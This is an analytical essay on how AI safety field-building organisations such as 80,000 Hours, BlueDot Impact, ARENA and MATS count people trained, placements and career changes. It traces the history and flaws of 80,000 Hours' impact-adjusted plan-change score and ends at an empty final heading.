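# Counting people trained and career changes as measures of AI safety field-building

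## What do programmes count, and what are the counts for?

Field-building is work that enlarges or strengthens a research field, mainly by recruiting, training, advising and connecting people. AI safety is the effort to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence through technical research and policy. Its field-builders run courses and fellowships, organise university groups, advise people on their careers and help employers find staff. Philanthropic donors pay for much of this work. A few dozen people worked full time on these risks in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by 80,000 Hours for people considering field-building. 80,000 Hours credits much of that growth to field-building and some to public interest in AI, but it is a field-builder itself and so has an interest in how the credit is divided.

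These organisations publish how many people they trained, how many alumni hold jobs in AI safety, and sometimes how many people changed career because of them.

### One route into the field

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer's account of moving into the field, illustrates how many programmes one person can pass through. The developer first considered AI safety in 2018, while using 80,000 Hours' career guide, but doubted their own suitability and only came back to it in 2022. They then used the reading list from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and took a bootcamp on machine-learning safety that paid a stipend. In 2023 they spent 453 hours on a project that began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and ended in a workshop paper. They also took part in ARENA, another bootcamp, and MATS, a research fellowship. The developer had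 planned to prepare for about six months and then get a job at an AI lab, but became an independent researcher instead. They rate the results of about three weeks' work for a bounty scheme at the UK government's AI Security Institute above those of either ARENA or MATS.

Organisers have in mind a sequence that starts with an introductory course. The largest provider covered here is BlueDot Impact, whose free online courses take 25 to 40 hours each, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most students begin with a general course on AI strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

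The next step for people who want to do technical work is a bootcamp. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) runs a five-week bootcamp in London, where students build and train small models, learn to analyse what happens inside a model, and write tests of what language models can do. In the summer of 2026 it received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. ML4Good, which also runs bootcamps, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want to move faster towards a fellowship, a job or their own project.

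A fellowship is a selective, usually funded programme in which participants do supervised research or policy work for weeks or months. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, gives them a budget for computing, and pairs them with mentors from independent research groups and from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. From 2026 it runs three cohorts a year.

Career advice can come at any point. 80,000 Hours (2026) offers one-to-one calls, a job board, a headhunting service for employers, a podcast, videos and a large website. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it narrowed its main focus from a wider range of problems to advanced AI, which also changed the kind of career move it hopes to bring about.

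Employers recognise these programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers what AI safety organisations want in a hire. BlueDot's courses were first on its list of programmes that respondents mentioned more than once, and MATS was third. Several respondents thought a course or fellowship could give a talented candidate, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough AI background for a job outside technical research.

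### From people reached to risk reduced

A field-building programme's intended results form a sequence: people reached, people trained, people placed, career changes attributed to the programme, research produced and risk reduced. Donors are paying for the last of these, but organisations can count only the earlier ones.

Reach is easy to measure. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports over three million views for a video about an incident with the chatbot Grok. A view counter provides such a figure within days, but it may count the same person more than once, and most viewers will never apply for anything.

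Programmes take the number of people trained from their own enrolment records, so the count is quick to produce and fairly exact. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a total above 10,000, up from 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022. But what counts as one person trained varies. BlueDot counts people who "have taken" its courses, while ARENA separates the 27 who started its summer programme from the 26 who finished. Someone who takes a 25-hour online course also counts the same as someone who does ten weeks of supervised research.

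Placements are harder to count because the person has left the programme. A placement rate is the share of a programme's alumni who hold a job, or do independent work, that the programme classes as AI safety. To work it out, someone has to write to the alumni, ask employers or look people up, and then decide which jobs qualify. For its job board, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations, got usable answers from 45 about where their best candidates came from, and learned of around 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. It expects its running total to be too low because it hears about some hires late or never. The total also includes some fellowships, including MATS, so 80,000 Hours can count someone as a placement while MATS counts the same person as a trainee.

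BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course page gives a less precise figure for people now working in the field ("100s") than for people trained ("10,000+").

Most of the argument about these figures concerns the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. If a graduate student takes a course and joins a safety team a year later, the course made a difference only to the extent that the student would otherwise have done something else, joined later, or done the job less well. Nobody can observe that alternative. An evaluator can ask the student to guess at it, or compare the student with similar people who didn't take the course, but both methods can go wrong.

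According to ARENA's summer report, six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety by the last day of the course, all starting within four months. All six had their offers before the course began. ARENA discloses this, but anyone who saw only the six jobs would naturally attribute them to the bootcamp.

In its guide to field-building, 80,000 Hours gives an estimate of BlueDot's impact that depends heavily on the counterfactual. BlueDot had by then reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This roughly treats one in ten of them as people who would otherwise be doing something else. But the 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. Using 1% would give about ten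 careers, and 50% about 500. 80,000 Hours acknowledges other simplifications, such as ignoring alumni who will later leave the field, but none of them affects the estimate as much.

Research output is easier to count because papers are public. MATS (2026) reports that its participants have co-authored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. This total doesn't show how many of the papers would exist anyway, perhaps with a different junior author beside the same mentor. Output is also slow to build up. When MATS advertised its previous cohort, it reported 160 papers and 7,800 citations. Citations have since grown by more than half, while the published count of researchers has stayed at "over 500".

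Programmes cannot measure how much they reduce risk. The outcome that matters is a catastrophe not happening, and to credit a researcher with some share of that, an evaluator would need to know which lines of research work. Some people even believe, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, that the field has so far done more harm than good, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development.

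So programmes mostly stop counting at placements, which makes practical sense because a placement is the last thing on the list that an organiser can establish by asking a factual question soon enough for the answer to be useful. Even placement data can come too late. Applications for MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship closed on 7 June, when its summer cohort was just starting, and MATS reports its placement rate only for alumni who finished before 2025. ARENA surveys participants just before the first day and again on the last, so its report can record intentions and job applications but very few results.

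### A headcount for the whole field

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field also count people. 80,000 Hours takes its 2025 figure from Stephen McAleese, who estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400.

McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and listed around 70 technical ones and just under 50 others. He checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and recent output, then estimated its staff by what he called an intuitive guess. Readers soon pointed out that Apart Research was in the technical list twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work counted as AI safety. An academic objected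 that the method misses university researchers whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and expected this undercounting to outweigh everything else. McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the field.

The growth curve is even less reliable, because he gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers every year from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

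80,000 Hours was still relying on the 2025 estimate in the spring of 2026. Its strategy page of May 2026 gives the figure as "a few thousand people", as does BlueDot's home page, but neither provides a breakdown, so it is hard to say whether the field grew or the definition broadened. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni have full-time AI safety roles and the whole field is 1,100 people, BlueDot taught about nine in ten of them, which is not believable. Either one count must be using a broader definition of an AI safety role, or the two describe different dates. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows and 300 others in 2026, about double the 2025 headcount. That total will include people who attend twice and people who do not stay in the field.

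Journalists also use headcounts to judge AI companies. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) observed that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and took that as a sign of the companies' priorities. The observation is fair, but a headcount, like a total of people trained, doesn't show what the people counted achieve.

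### When someone is rewarded for the number

Field-builders use their counts in several ways. MATS and BlueDot quote theirs when recruiting applicants. ARENA checks its results against its four aims of finding good participants, improving their skills, connecting them with the field and speeding up their move into it. 80,000 Hours evaluates its impact centrally to answer strategic questions and improve its services, and at one time converted career changes into a points total, the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC). Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also ran surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

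Some of these uses can make the number less informative. When people are rewarded for a measure, its link to what it stands for weakens. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a bootcamp's alumni tend to find safety jobs because the teaching is good, so the placement rate is a reasonable guide to the teaching. If a donor starts to pay by placement rate, the organisers can raise it by teaching better, by admitting people who already have job offers, or by defining safety jobs more loosely. The rate goes up in each case, so the donor can no longer learn much about the teaching from it.

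A Goodhart effect requires that somebody be rewarded for the number, with money, status or a job. McAleese's headcount has plenty of errors, but they are ordinary ones, since no organisation's income depends on its row in his list. If companies began to fear columns like Olson's, they could respond by moving engineers into teams with "safety" in the name. Even an explicit target does not always determine what a team does. 80,000 Hours sets targets for clicks on its job board, but missed them in late 2025 because the team had decided that building a new user portal mattered more. To show a Goodhart effect, a critic has to find both the reward and a change in behaviour that resulted from it.

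Critics say these counts overstate what programmes caused, reward recruitment over the quality of research, and push programmes towards applicants who are easy to place. The first criticism could be true even if nobody had ever been rewarded for the figures. The other two depend on what the people who read the figures do with them.

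## How did 80,000 Hours turn career changes into a score?

80,000 Hours used the term "plan change" for a change in someone's intended or actual career that it attributed to its own help. In 2014 it counted plan changes. By the end of 2018 it was rating each one to estimate its worth and adding up the ratings, and the total had reached about 6,000 points.

80,000 Hours also counted career changes outside AI safety. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. More than a third of the first 107 people it counted were "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Over the next few years it put more weight on catastrophic risks, and by 2018 it rated AI safety among the top careers.

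### What counted as a change

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted someone as having made a significant plan change if they said their confidence in pursuing some mission, cause or next step had changed by at least 20 percentage points, they credited 80,000 Hours with the change, and there was a plausible story of how it had happened. In its example, a reader expects to go to medical school with probability 55% and law school with probability 45%. If an article moves those probabilities to 75% and 25%, the change just meets the threshold, even though medical school was already the reader's first choice. Staff also counted anyone who said their first choice had changed.

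By December 2013, 80,000 Hours had found 107 cases. Of these, 58 came from a survey, 20 from an evaluation of the coaching service and 19 from a blog post, and staff already knew of the other 10. Staff picked ten cases at random, wrote up each story and asked the person to correct it. That is a good check on the facts, but someone can accurately describe how an article persuaded them and still be wrong about what they would have done without it. About a quarter of the 107 knew the staff personally. 80,000 Hours thought it was more likely to have overstated its influence on the group than understated it.

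In 2015, 80,000 Hours dropped the threshold. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* required someone to say that the organisation had caused them to change their intended career path, and that they thought the change would increase their lifetime impact. In practice, people answered "yes" to a survey question, named the old path and the new one, and said what had caused the switch, such as an article or a coaching session.

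80,000 Hours would count a career change for a student with no plans who settled on a specific path, or for someone who left academia for politics or moved from maths to economics. People who kept the same career would also count if they gave away an extra 10% of their income. 80,000 Hours at first excluded changes of degree course, then decided that these affect the rest of a career enough to include. It did not count people who felt surer of a decision they had already made, or who considered a new option and rejected it. An internship in another area did not count if the person then went into the field they had always planned on. Nor did a change of mind about which cause mattered most, if the person kept the same job and gave to the same charities.

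The new definition was easier to apply, because few people can say whether their confidence has moved by 20%. The old rule also technically covered someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same plan, though staff never counted such cases, and 80,000 Hours thought its wording confused causation with attribution. But the new definition still relied on respondents to say what had caused the change, and an intention was enough to qualify.

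80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes an annual survey that offered one random respondent a $200 prize and received 218 responses. Of the respondents, 85 said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their plans significantly. Because people chose whether to respond, we can't use the 85 to estimate what share of all readers changed their plans.

### Why count first and value later?

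At this stage 80,000 Hours thought of its total impact as the number of plan changes multiplied by their average value. It updated the number every month, and the new definition made it fairly unambiguous. The average value, which it estimated only once every year or two, depended on harder questions, such as whether the new career was really better and whether another group would have brought about the same change. Estimating the value separately kept those questions from delaying the monthly count.

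The number of career changes tracks their total value as long as the average value per change stays roughly the same between evaluations. If the organisation starts to attract many people who make small changes, the count can rise sharply while the total value barely increases.

80,000 Hours recorded 353 new plan changes in 2015, up from 74 in 2014, an increase of 377%, according to its *Update on number of significant plan changes*. In October 2015 it began to score each change by how much extra impact it expected to result. Measured by those scores, growth was only 120%, about a third of the growth in the raw count.

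### How the ratings worked

The impact-adjusted total, or IASPC, was the sum of the scores that staff gave to individual changes. At first the only scores were 0.1, 1 and 10. A typical change scored at 1 was taking the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10% of lifetime income to effective charities. A change might score 10 if someone, largely because of 80,000 Hours, had gone to work for a highly effective organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, or had begun giving such organisations more than $100,000 a year. Staff gave 0.1 when someone was building useful skills and credentials but less clearly aiming at an important problem, or when their new plan was not obviously better than the old one.

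These small changes soon made up most of the raw count. In 2016, 793 of the 1,465 new plan changes (54%) scored 0.1, but they contributed 79 of the year's 922 points (9%).

*Is EA Growing?* (Hurford and Savoie, 2017) gathered figures on the growth of effective altruism. Somebody from 80,000 Hours urged Hurford and Savoie to use the points instead of the raw count of plan changes, and they did. Another reader asked why they could not publish both. The reply was that some plan changes were worth over 100 times as much as others, and that the smallest ones dominated the raw count. The count could therefore rise while the total value of the changes fell.

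In *80,000 Hours annual review released*, Benjamin Todd (2017), who then ran 80,000 Hours, valued an average career change rated 1 at $7,000 and one rated 100 at over $1 million. On those figures, a year with 100 more pledges and one fewer top-rated career change would have a much higher raw count but be worth less.

I would not want to use the raw count to run an organisation if that is even roughly right. But the points are only an improvement if staff can tell a career change worth 1 point from one worth 100. The raw count needs much less judgement, so I think the reader who wanted both measures had a reasonable case.

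By the time Todd wrote, his organisation, 80,000 Hours, had decided that its top rating of 10 covered cases that differed in value by a factor of at least 100. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) therefore added ratings of 100 and 1,000 for the more valuable cases. The next year, 80,000 Hours dropped the 0.1 rating because those cases added so little, and formally introduced negative ratings for people whose careers it had made worse. It had recorded five such people by the end of 2018 and expected that it had missed others.

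To choose a rating, staff considered how likely the person was to make the change anyway and how much more good they would do than on their old path. If a new career would do 200 points' worth of extra good, but the person had a 50% chance of ending up in it without help, the change would be worth 100 points. If they would certainly have made the same move two years later, 80,000 Hours could take credit only for those two years. A change that would have happened later anyway is called a speed-up.

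In its annual review for December 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that these adjustments could cut the value of a career change by 80% or more, or by 20% or less. One of the review's examples is a law student who had planned to go into corporate law and donate, or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and introduced the student to people in the field, which led to an internship and a job offer. The student put the chance of being on this path without 80,000 Hours at under 5%. Staff thought that was probably too low but still rated the change highly. Another example, scored on the same scale, is a former lawyer who estimated that 80,000 Hours had got him into this kind of work two years earlier than otherwise.

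For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study and usually asked donors or relevant organisations what the change was worth. If someone had gone into AI safety research, staff might ask a couple of researchers to guess at that person's potential. Staff gave lower ratings to plans that had not yet led to anything, and could revise a rating later.

This process is more careful than asking people whether the website changed their careers, but the scores are still judgements made without a strict formula, on a scale where each step up multiplies the score by ten. In its longer notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours suspected that staff had become stricter during the year about what deserved a 10, and that this had made its count of new 10s about 20% too low. At the time, it was still writing a detailed scoring guide with examples.

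### Where the 6,000 points came from

The table shows the plan changes recorded from 2013 to 2018, with typical cases from the notes to the 2018 review. The points and percentages come from multiplying each rating by the number of entries.

| Rating | Typical case | Entries | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the Giving What We Can pledge, or switched degree to build skills | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
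| 10 | Started graduate school aiming at AI safety, or took a junior job at an effective altruist charity | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | Became an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, or a manager at an effective altruist charity | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | Like a 100, but with roughly ten times the impact | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Total before deductions | | 2,140 | 6,316 | 100% |

About 93% of the entries have a rating of 1, and together they account for 31% of the points. The 21 highest-rated entries make up 1% of the list and account for 47% of the points.

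80,000 Hours gave its total as 5,981, which is lower than the table's 6,316. Downgraded and harmful cases account for roughly 100 points of the difference. The rest comes from people whose ratings rose. Someone who went from 10 to 100 appears in both rows of the table and counts for 110 points there, but adds only 100 to the official total. Because of this double counting, the table covers somewhat fewer than 2,140 people, and the person rated 1,000 may also be one of the 20 rated 100.

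The number of career changes rated 1 is partly an estimate. In 2018, staff skimmed all the responses to the website's surveys for possible 10s, then examined a random sample of the rest to estimate the number of 1s. This was a sensible way to save time on cases that had little effect on the total, but it means staff did not individually check all 487 of the new 1s counted that year.

A person could receive a 10 without having started a new job. According to the notes, a 10 often went to someone with roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a career that would score 100. 80,000 Hours estimated that 30% of the people who received a 10 in 2017 had changed their plans but had not yet passed a milestone. Most of these had applied to a graduate programme and were waiting for an offer. Another 30% had passed a milestone but were still preparing, for instance by studying, and 40% had started to have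 an impact. Staff usually wanted evidence that a person had followed through before they gave a 100.

80,000 Hours thought the gaps between the ratings were still too small. Its best guess at the end of 2018 was that the four ratings should be worth 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points. These values would raise the official total to 7,187, and the top 21 entries would supply about 65% of the points before deductions. Bringing the score closer to the organisation's own beliefs about value would therefore make it depend more on a small number of people.

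### One person can change the trend

The total rose by 2,211 points in 2017 and by 1,713 in 2018. The annual increase fell by 23%, mainly because 2018 had no new case rated 1,000.

The one career change scored at 1,000 probably added about 900 points in 2017, because it was first recorded in 2016 and staff upgraded it the following year. That is about 41% of the 2017 score of 2,211. The estimate fits the 2018 review, according to which the annual score would have grown by 31% without this case. Subtracting 900 from the 2017 score leaves 1,311, and the 2018 score of 1,713 is 31% higher than that. With the case included, the score fell by 23%.

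A raw count of new entries would have shown a 22% drop, from 685 in 2017 to 535 in 2018, even though the number rated 100 rose from two to ten. The drop was mostly in entries rated 1, and 80,000 Hours attributed it mainly to putting less effort into finding them. It had removed several prominent survey appeals from its website, and the number of people who filled in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

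Staff had put the chance of finding a second 1,000-point career change at only 25–50%, so they were not surprised to find none. For 2019, they predicted between 600 and 4,000 points under the new weights. A range that wide makes the annual score nearly useless for judging whether a team had a good year.

Delay makes this worse, because 80,000 Hours counted points in the year when its staff learned of a change or revised its rating. People who reported a change worth 10 did so about two years, on average, after joining the newsletter. As 80,000 Hours acknowledged, the changes worth 100 that it recorded in 2018 came mainly from earlier work, and it did not treat them as proof that its 2018 work had gone well.

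The revisions to the scale also make it hard to compare years. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours in 2017 and planned to ask later how many points it had gained. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points for 2017. On the scale in use at the time of the forecast, the total was 1,205. With the new ratings of 100 and 1,000, the total for the same people was about 2,400, later corrected to 2,211, which is well above the 1,500 in the forecast.

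I don't think the evidence points to a Goodhart effect, even though money was at stake and the number went up. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had already concluded that the 10s deserved somewhat more weight than 80,000 Hours gave them. 80,000 Hours had also set a target of tripling its points in 2017, but dropped it halfway through the year because it had decided that the old scale undervalued its best cases. It aimed for 40 new 10s instead and got 50. If it had cared only about its score, it would have been easier to keep collecting pledges. Still, a donor who watched the total without reading the definitions could easily have mistaken the change of scale for better results.

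### What did a point cost, and what was it worth?

80,000 Hours used the score to argue that its work was good value. In 2014, before it introduced points, it put its costs at £3,500 per plan change, including the money its staff could have donated if they had taken well-paid jobs instead. By late 2016 it had spent about £700,000 and recorded just over 1,500 points. *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (80,000 Hours, 2016) put the cost at £470 per point, or about £1,000 with a rough allowance for what the staff could have done otherwise. The fundraising appeal *Why donate to 80,000 Hours* put the cost of an additional point at under £250.

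The next year its spending nearly doubled, but it reported a flat cost per point, which was true only on the new scale. On the old scale, dividing each year's spending by the points added that year gives a cost per point of about $440 in 2016 and about $640 in 2017.

By the end of 2018 the organisation had spent $3.2 million and 27 years of full-time staff work. It reported spending $45,000 and 0.45 years of work per 100 points, but these two figures seem to use different totals. The $45,000 matches the re-weighted total of 7,187 points, while the 0.45 years matches the original total of 5,981, which would give about $54,000 per 100 points. This discrepancy matters little compared with the uncertainty about what 100 points were worth.

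80,000 Hours asked people to value career changes in "donor dollars". In the 2017 version, people imagined that a plan change had never happened and estimated how much extra money a fund supporting similar work would have to receive instead for the outcome to be equally good. The estimate was meant to account for the chance that the person would have changed plans anyway, the good they would have done on their old path, the risk that they drop out, and the possibility that the benefits are years away.

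Staff made such estimates for the ten most valuable changes up to then, in most cases with at least two outside opinions. They valued one person's change at $20 million, with a range from $700,000 to $60 million. That was 36% of the $55.8 million they estimated for all plan changes. The total was 9.6 times the organisation's costs, including the value of its staff's time. If the top case were worth only $700,000, the total would still be about six times the costs. But some of the evidence was thin. The $7,000 average for about 1,500 changes rated 1 came from a sample of ten. The estimates for the top cases drew heavily on a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism, and a year later 80,000 Hours decided that it should have been more sceptical of the results. For example, it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits take up.

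For its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers how much money they would consider as valuable as getting someone several years sooner into the kind of role rated 100. They typically said $1–3 million, which is 22 to 67 times the stated cost of $45,000. 80,000 Hours' own estimate was more modest. It thought a typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work about as useful as that of its own staff, which is a little over twice the 0.45 years of staff time each change had taken.

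These answers differ by at least a factor of ten, partly because they count different costs. The $45,000 leaves out what else the staff could have achieved with their time, which 80,000 Hours considered its largest cost, while the comparison in years of work leaves out the money. In the review, 80,000 Hours acknowledged significant reasons why the dollar method might overstate its impact, and it planned to improve its evaluation the following year. It advised donors to make their own assessments, but offered more information about its costs and plan changes only to those considering gifts of over $100,000, so smaller donors had to judge from the published examples and the total.

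## Why did 80,000 Hours abandon the score, and what does it use now?

80,000 Hours gave up its points total in 2019, after an analyst at Coefficient Giving questioned some of the people behind its highest-rated cases and estimated that 80,000 Hours had claimed about twice the credit it deserved. Using the total as a target had already caused trouble two years earlier.

### The target for 2017

80,000 Hours (2016) said it had introduced the ratings so that many small career changes would not look like rapid growth. It aimed to triple its monthly score during 2016 and did so by November, but most of the extra points still came from small changes. The number of changes rated 1, such as giving pledges, rose from 144 in 2015 to 653 in 2016, while the number rated 10 rose only from 11 to 19.

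80,000 Hours concluded that it was better at interesting people in its ideas than at getting them into the careers it valued most, and decided to focus on the latter in 2017. It then set a target of tripling the score again.

These two aims conflicted. Tripling the 2016 total of 922 points meant scoring about 2,770. If the number of smaller changes had held steady, staff would have needed about 200 changes rated 10, more than ten times as many as the year before. But changes of that size took about two years to come in, so most of the candidates for 2017 were already readers in 2015, when the site had about a third of the traffic. Staff could collect points more quickly by finding well over a thousand extra people making small changes.

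The projects planned for the year suited that quicker way because they included work on the introductory career guide and general-interest articles, which mostly lead to changes rated 1. Staff finished four of the five projects on their list but would still have missed the target. They dropped the target partway through the year and from June tried only to increase the number of changes rated 10.

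By then the advisers had also stopped giving workshops and gone back to one-to-one calls. Calls reached fewer people than workshops but produced more points per hour and many more changes rated 10. An article on AI risk with about 3,000 readers a month ended with an offer of help, which brought in one or two excellent candidates for advice each month. In September 2017 the website had about 163,000 visitors, and staff advised 41 people. They expected about four of them to make a change rated 10 within six months.

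*Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that 80,000 Hours maintained until early 2023, includes the tripling target. 80,000 Hours thinks that if it had thought harder about its plans and measures, it would have started on specialist articles earlier and been more effective for several months. The target clearly conflicted with the goal, though the harm was modest and the staff corrected the mistake themselves. It probably helped that they kept a separate count for each rating, because the total alone would have looked like a great success in 2016.

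The replacement target had a weakness too, because the count depended partly on how hard staff looked for career changes. In two months of 2017, when they made a special effort to look, they recorded 11 and 13 new changes rated 10, compared with about seven in other months late in the year.

### Cotra's check

In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported ten new changes rated 100, as many as in all its previous years combined. It took this as encouraging evidence that it had a repeatable way of producing such changes, though it acknowledged that they had also needed help from many other people.

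Ajeya Cotra, the analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people who had made the top changes in that review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as significantly smaller than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated by a factor of two the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked.

80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. When it reviewed its earlier claims, five changes it had rated 100 or more failed its new, stricter standard. The 2018 list had 21 changes with those ratings, so about a quarter dropped out. 80,000 Hours was unsure how far to lower its other estimates, but believed its new standard was close to Cotra's.

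Removing five cases would cut the score by far less than half. At 100 points each, they would account for 500 of about 6,000 points, or 1,400 if one of them was the single change rated 1,000. If the factor of two applies to the whole score, most of the correction has to come from giving 80,000 Hours less credit for career changes that still count.

80,000 Hours decided that it had overestimated how easily it could cause a "trajectory change", a change in the long-term direction of someone's career that would not have happened otherwise. The error was largest for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in that movement often help people change career. There had been signs of this in its own figures. In 2017, 80,000 Hours mainly advised people with some involvement in effective altruism, but only about 10% of those involved in the movement had first heard of it through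 80,000 Hours. When staff asked 13 people with changes rated 100 what had mattered most, five named 80,000 Hours' one-to-one advice and four named a conversation with someone in the community.

One of its published examples shows how much the answer can depend on the wording of the question. A student went to the first 80,000 Hours talk in 2011, pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000, and became a consultant. In 2018, 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill, one of its co-founders, independently encouraged her to apply for an administrative post at two Oxford research institutes, which she got. She might never have joined the movement without the 2011 talk, but MacAskill would still have suggested the job if 80,000 Hours had not approached her in 2018. If an interviewer asks only whether she would be in the post "without 80,000 Hours", she may answer about either the talk or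 the 2018 approach.

How much a factor of two matters depends on what a point was worth. The factor doubles the stated cost of 100 points to $90,000, which is still far below the sums donors and researchers had named for a change rated 100. But 80,000 Hours also made a more modest estimate in years of work, and by that estimate the minimum gain is now only slightly larger than the staff time spent.

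Cotra's factor of two is a rough estimate because she questioned only some of the people, and they were still guessing how their lives would otherwise have gone. The more worrying result for the score is that people gave different answers when asked more carefully.

### What else was wrong with the score?

80,000 Hours also found that it had not properly subtracted what people may give up in speed-ups, which are career changes that would have happened later anyway. Suppose an engineer moves into AI safety two years early. The move adds two years of safety work, but the engineer might otherwise have spent those years at a technology company and arrived with better skills and more contacts, which 80,000 Hours calls career capital. The evaluator should subtract the value of that missed career capital from the value of the extra work.

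It also admitted that its estimates of opportunity cost (what its staff and money could have achieved elsewhere) were conceptually confused and had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was. Its case studies often sounded more optimistic than staff intended. Ratings were inconsistent because the standards were not clear enough. The stricter standard for a 10 had biased recent scores downward, while excessive credit had biased them upward.

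The score took a lot of effort to produce, but many donors did not find it useful, and often it did not help 80,000 Hours set its own priorities. For example, managers could not use it to tell whether the one-to-one advisers were improving. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1.0 point for each hour it spent advising people in 2014–2016, 0.7 for June to December 2017 and 0.3 for 2018. Staff thought the decline was mainly due to delay, since people took 1.2 years on average to get from advice to a rating of 100, and some took more than three. One person also supplied over half the points for the latest group.

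The count also depended on how 80,000 Hours reached people with its surveys. In April 2019 it removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, and for about eight months new subscriptions were about 40% lower. People who change careers are much more likely to fill in the impact survey if they get the newsletter, so 80,000 Hours thought the decision might have made its evaluation worse as well as shrinking its audience.

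### Two new ways to count

80,000 Hours spent about one person-year in 2019 working on two replacements for the score. It described them in a review that it wrote that November, held back until it had heard from some of its largest donors, and released in April 2020.

For the first method, staff pick out the "top plan changes", the few they expect to account for most of the total value. They investigate each one in depth, asking what other influences were important and what the person would have done otherwise. They no longer take people's word that 80,000 Hours changed the direction of their career. Staff express the result in discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). A peak year is a year of work at the person's most productive. Staff adjust it for how valuable the work is, and discount it if it lies further in the future.

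In a simplified example with invented numbers, someone is likely to do ten peak years of AI safety research. There is a 40% chance that they would not have done any of it without 80,000 Hours, which leaves four years. If the work is half as valuable as the benchmark work, the four years count as two. If most of it is far enough in the future to warrant a 50% discount, the career change is worth one DIPY.

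The adjustment for value is the hardest to defend to an outsider. One researcher who looked at 80,000 Hours from a donor's point of view objected that this adjustment is probably the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, because some causes may be many times more important than others. A donor who doubts that AI is dangerous, or who suspects that sending people into AI makes matters worse, could value the same career at zero or less, and more careful interviews would not settle that disagreement.

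Under the second method, the criteria-based plan change, a person qualifies if they took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Everyone who qualifies counts as one, so staff don't have to weigh careers against each other. 80,000 Hours wanted a measure that covered more people, was quicker to apply, was easier for donors to follow, and led to more agreement between staff members.

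The rule can count someone whose career has not changed direction, as another of the 2018 examples shows. A policy adviser in the New Zealand government was already committed to reducing existential risk when he applied for advice. He went on to a master's degree at Georgetown University in Washington, and put the chance that he would be on this path without 80,000 Hours at under 50%, so he would easily pass the 30% test. But he thought he would otherwise be taking a less prestigious degree at home, or still working in government, with the same long-term aim.

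In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based changes and 12 new top changes. It also removed one earlier top change after reassessing it, for a net gain of 11 top changes. Based on its new methods, it now thought it had produced fewer career changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget. It was not sure why, but its best guess was that rapid audience growth up to 2017 had brought a one-off supply of people who were easy to help.

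In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 of them, about a quarter, had made a criteria-based change. Staff who read the responses thought 19 were the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 were moderately impressive.

The expected number of careers that 80,000 Hours changed among these 266 people could be anywhere from about 80 to 266. It would be about 80 if each person had exactly a 30% chance of doing something else without 80,000 Hours, and 266 if all of them certainly would have. Respondents estimated that chance themselves, so the faster method still relies on the kind of judgement that Cotra had found to be unreliable.

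### Why not rely on one number?

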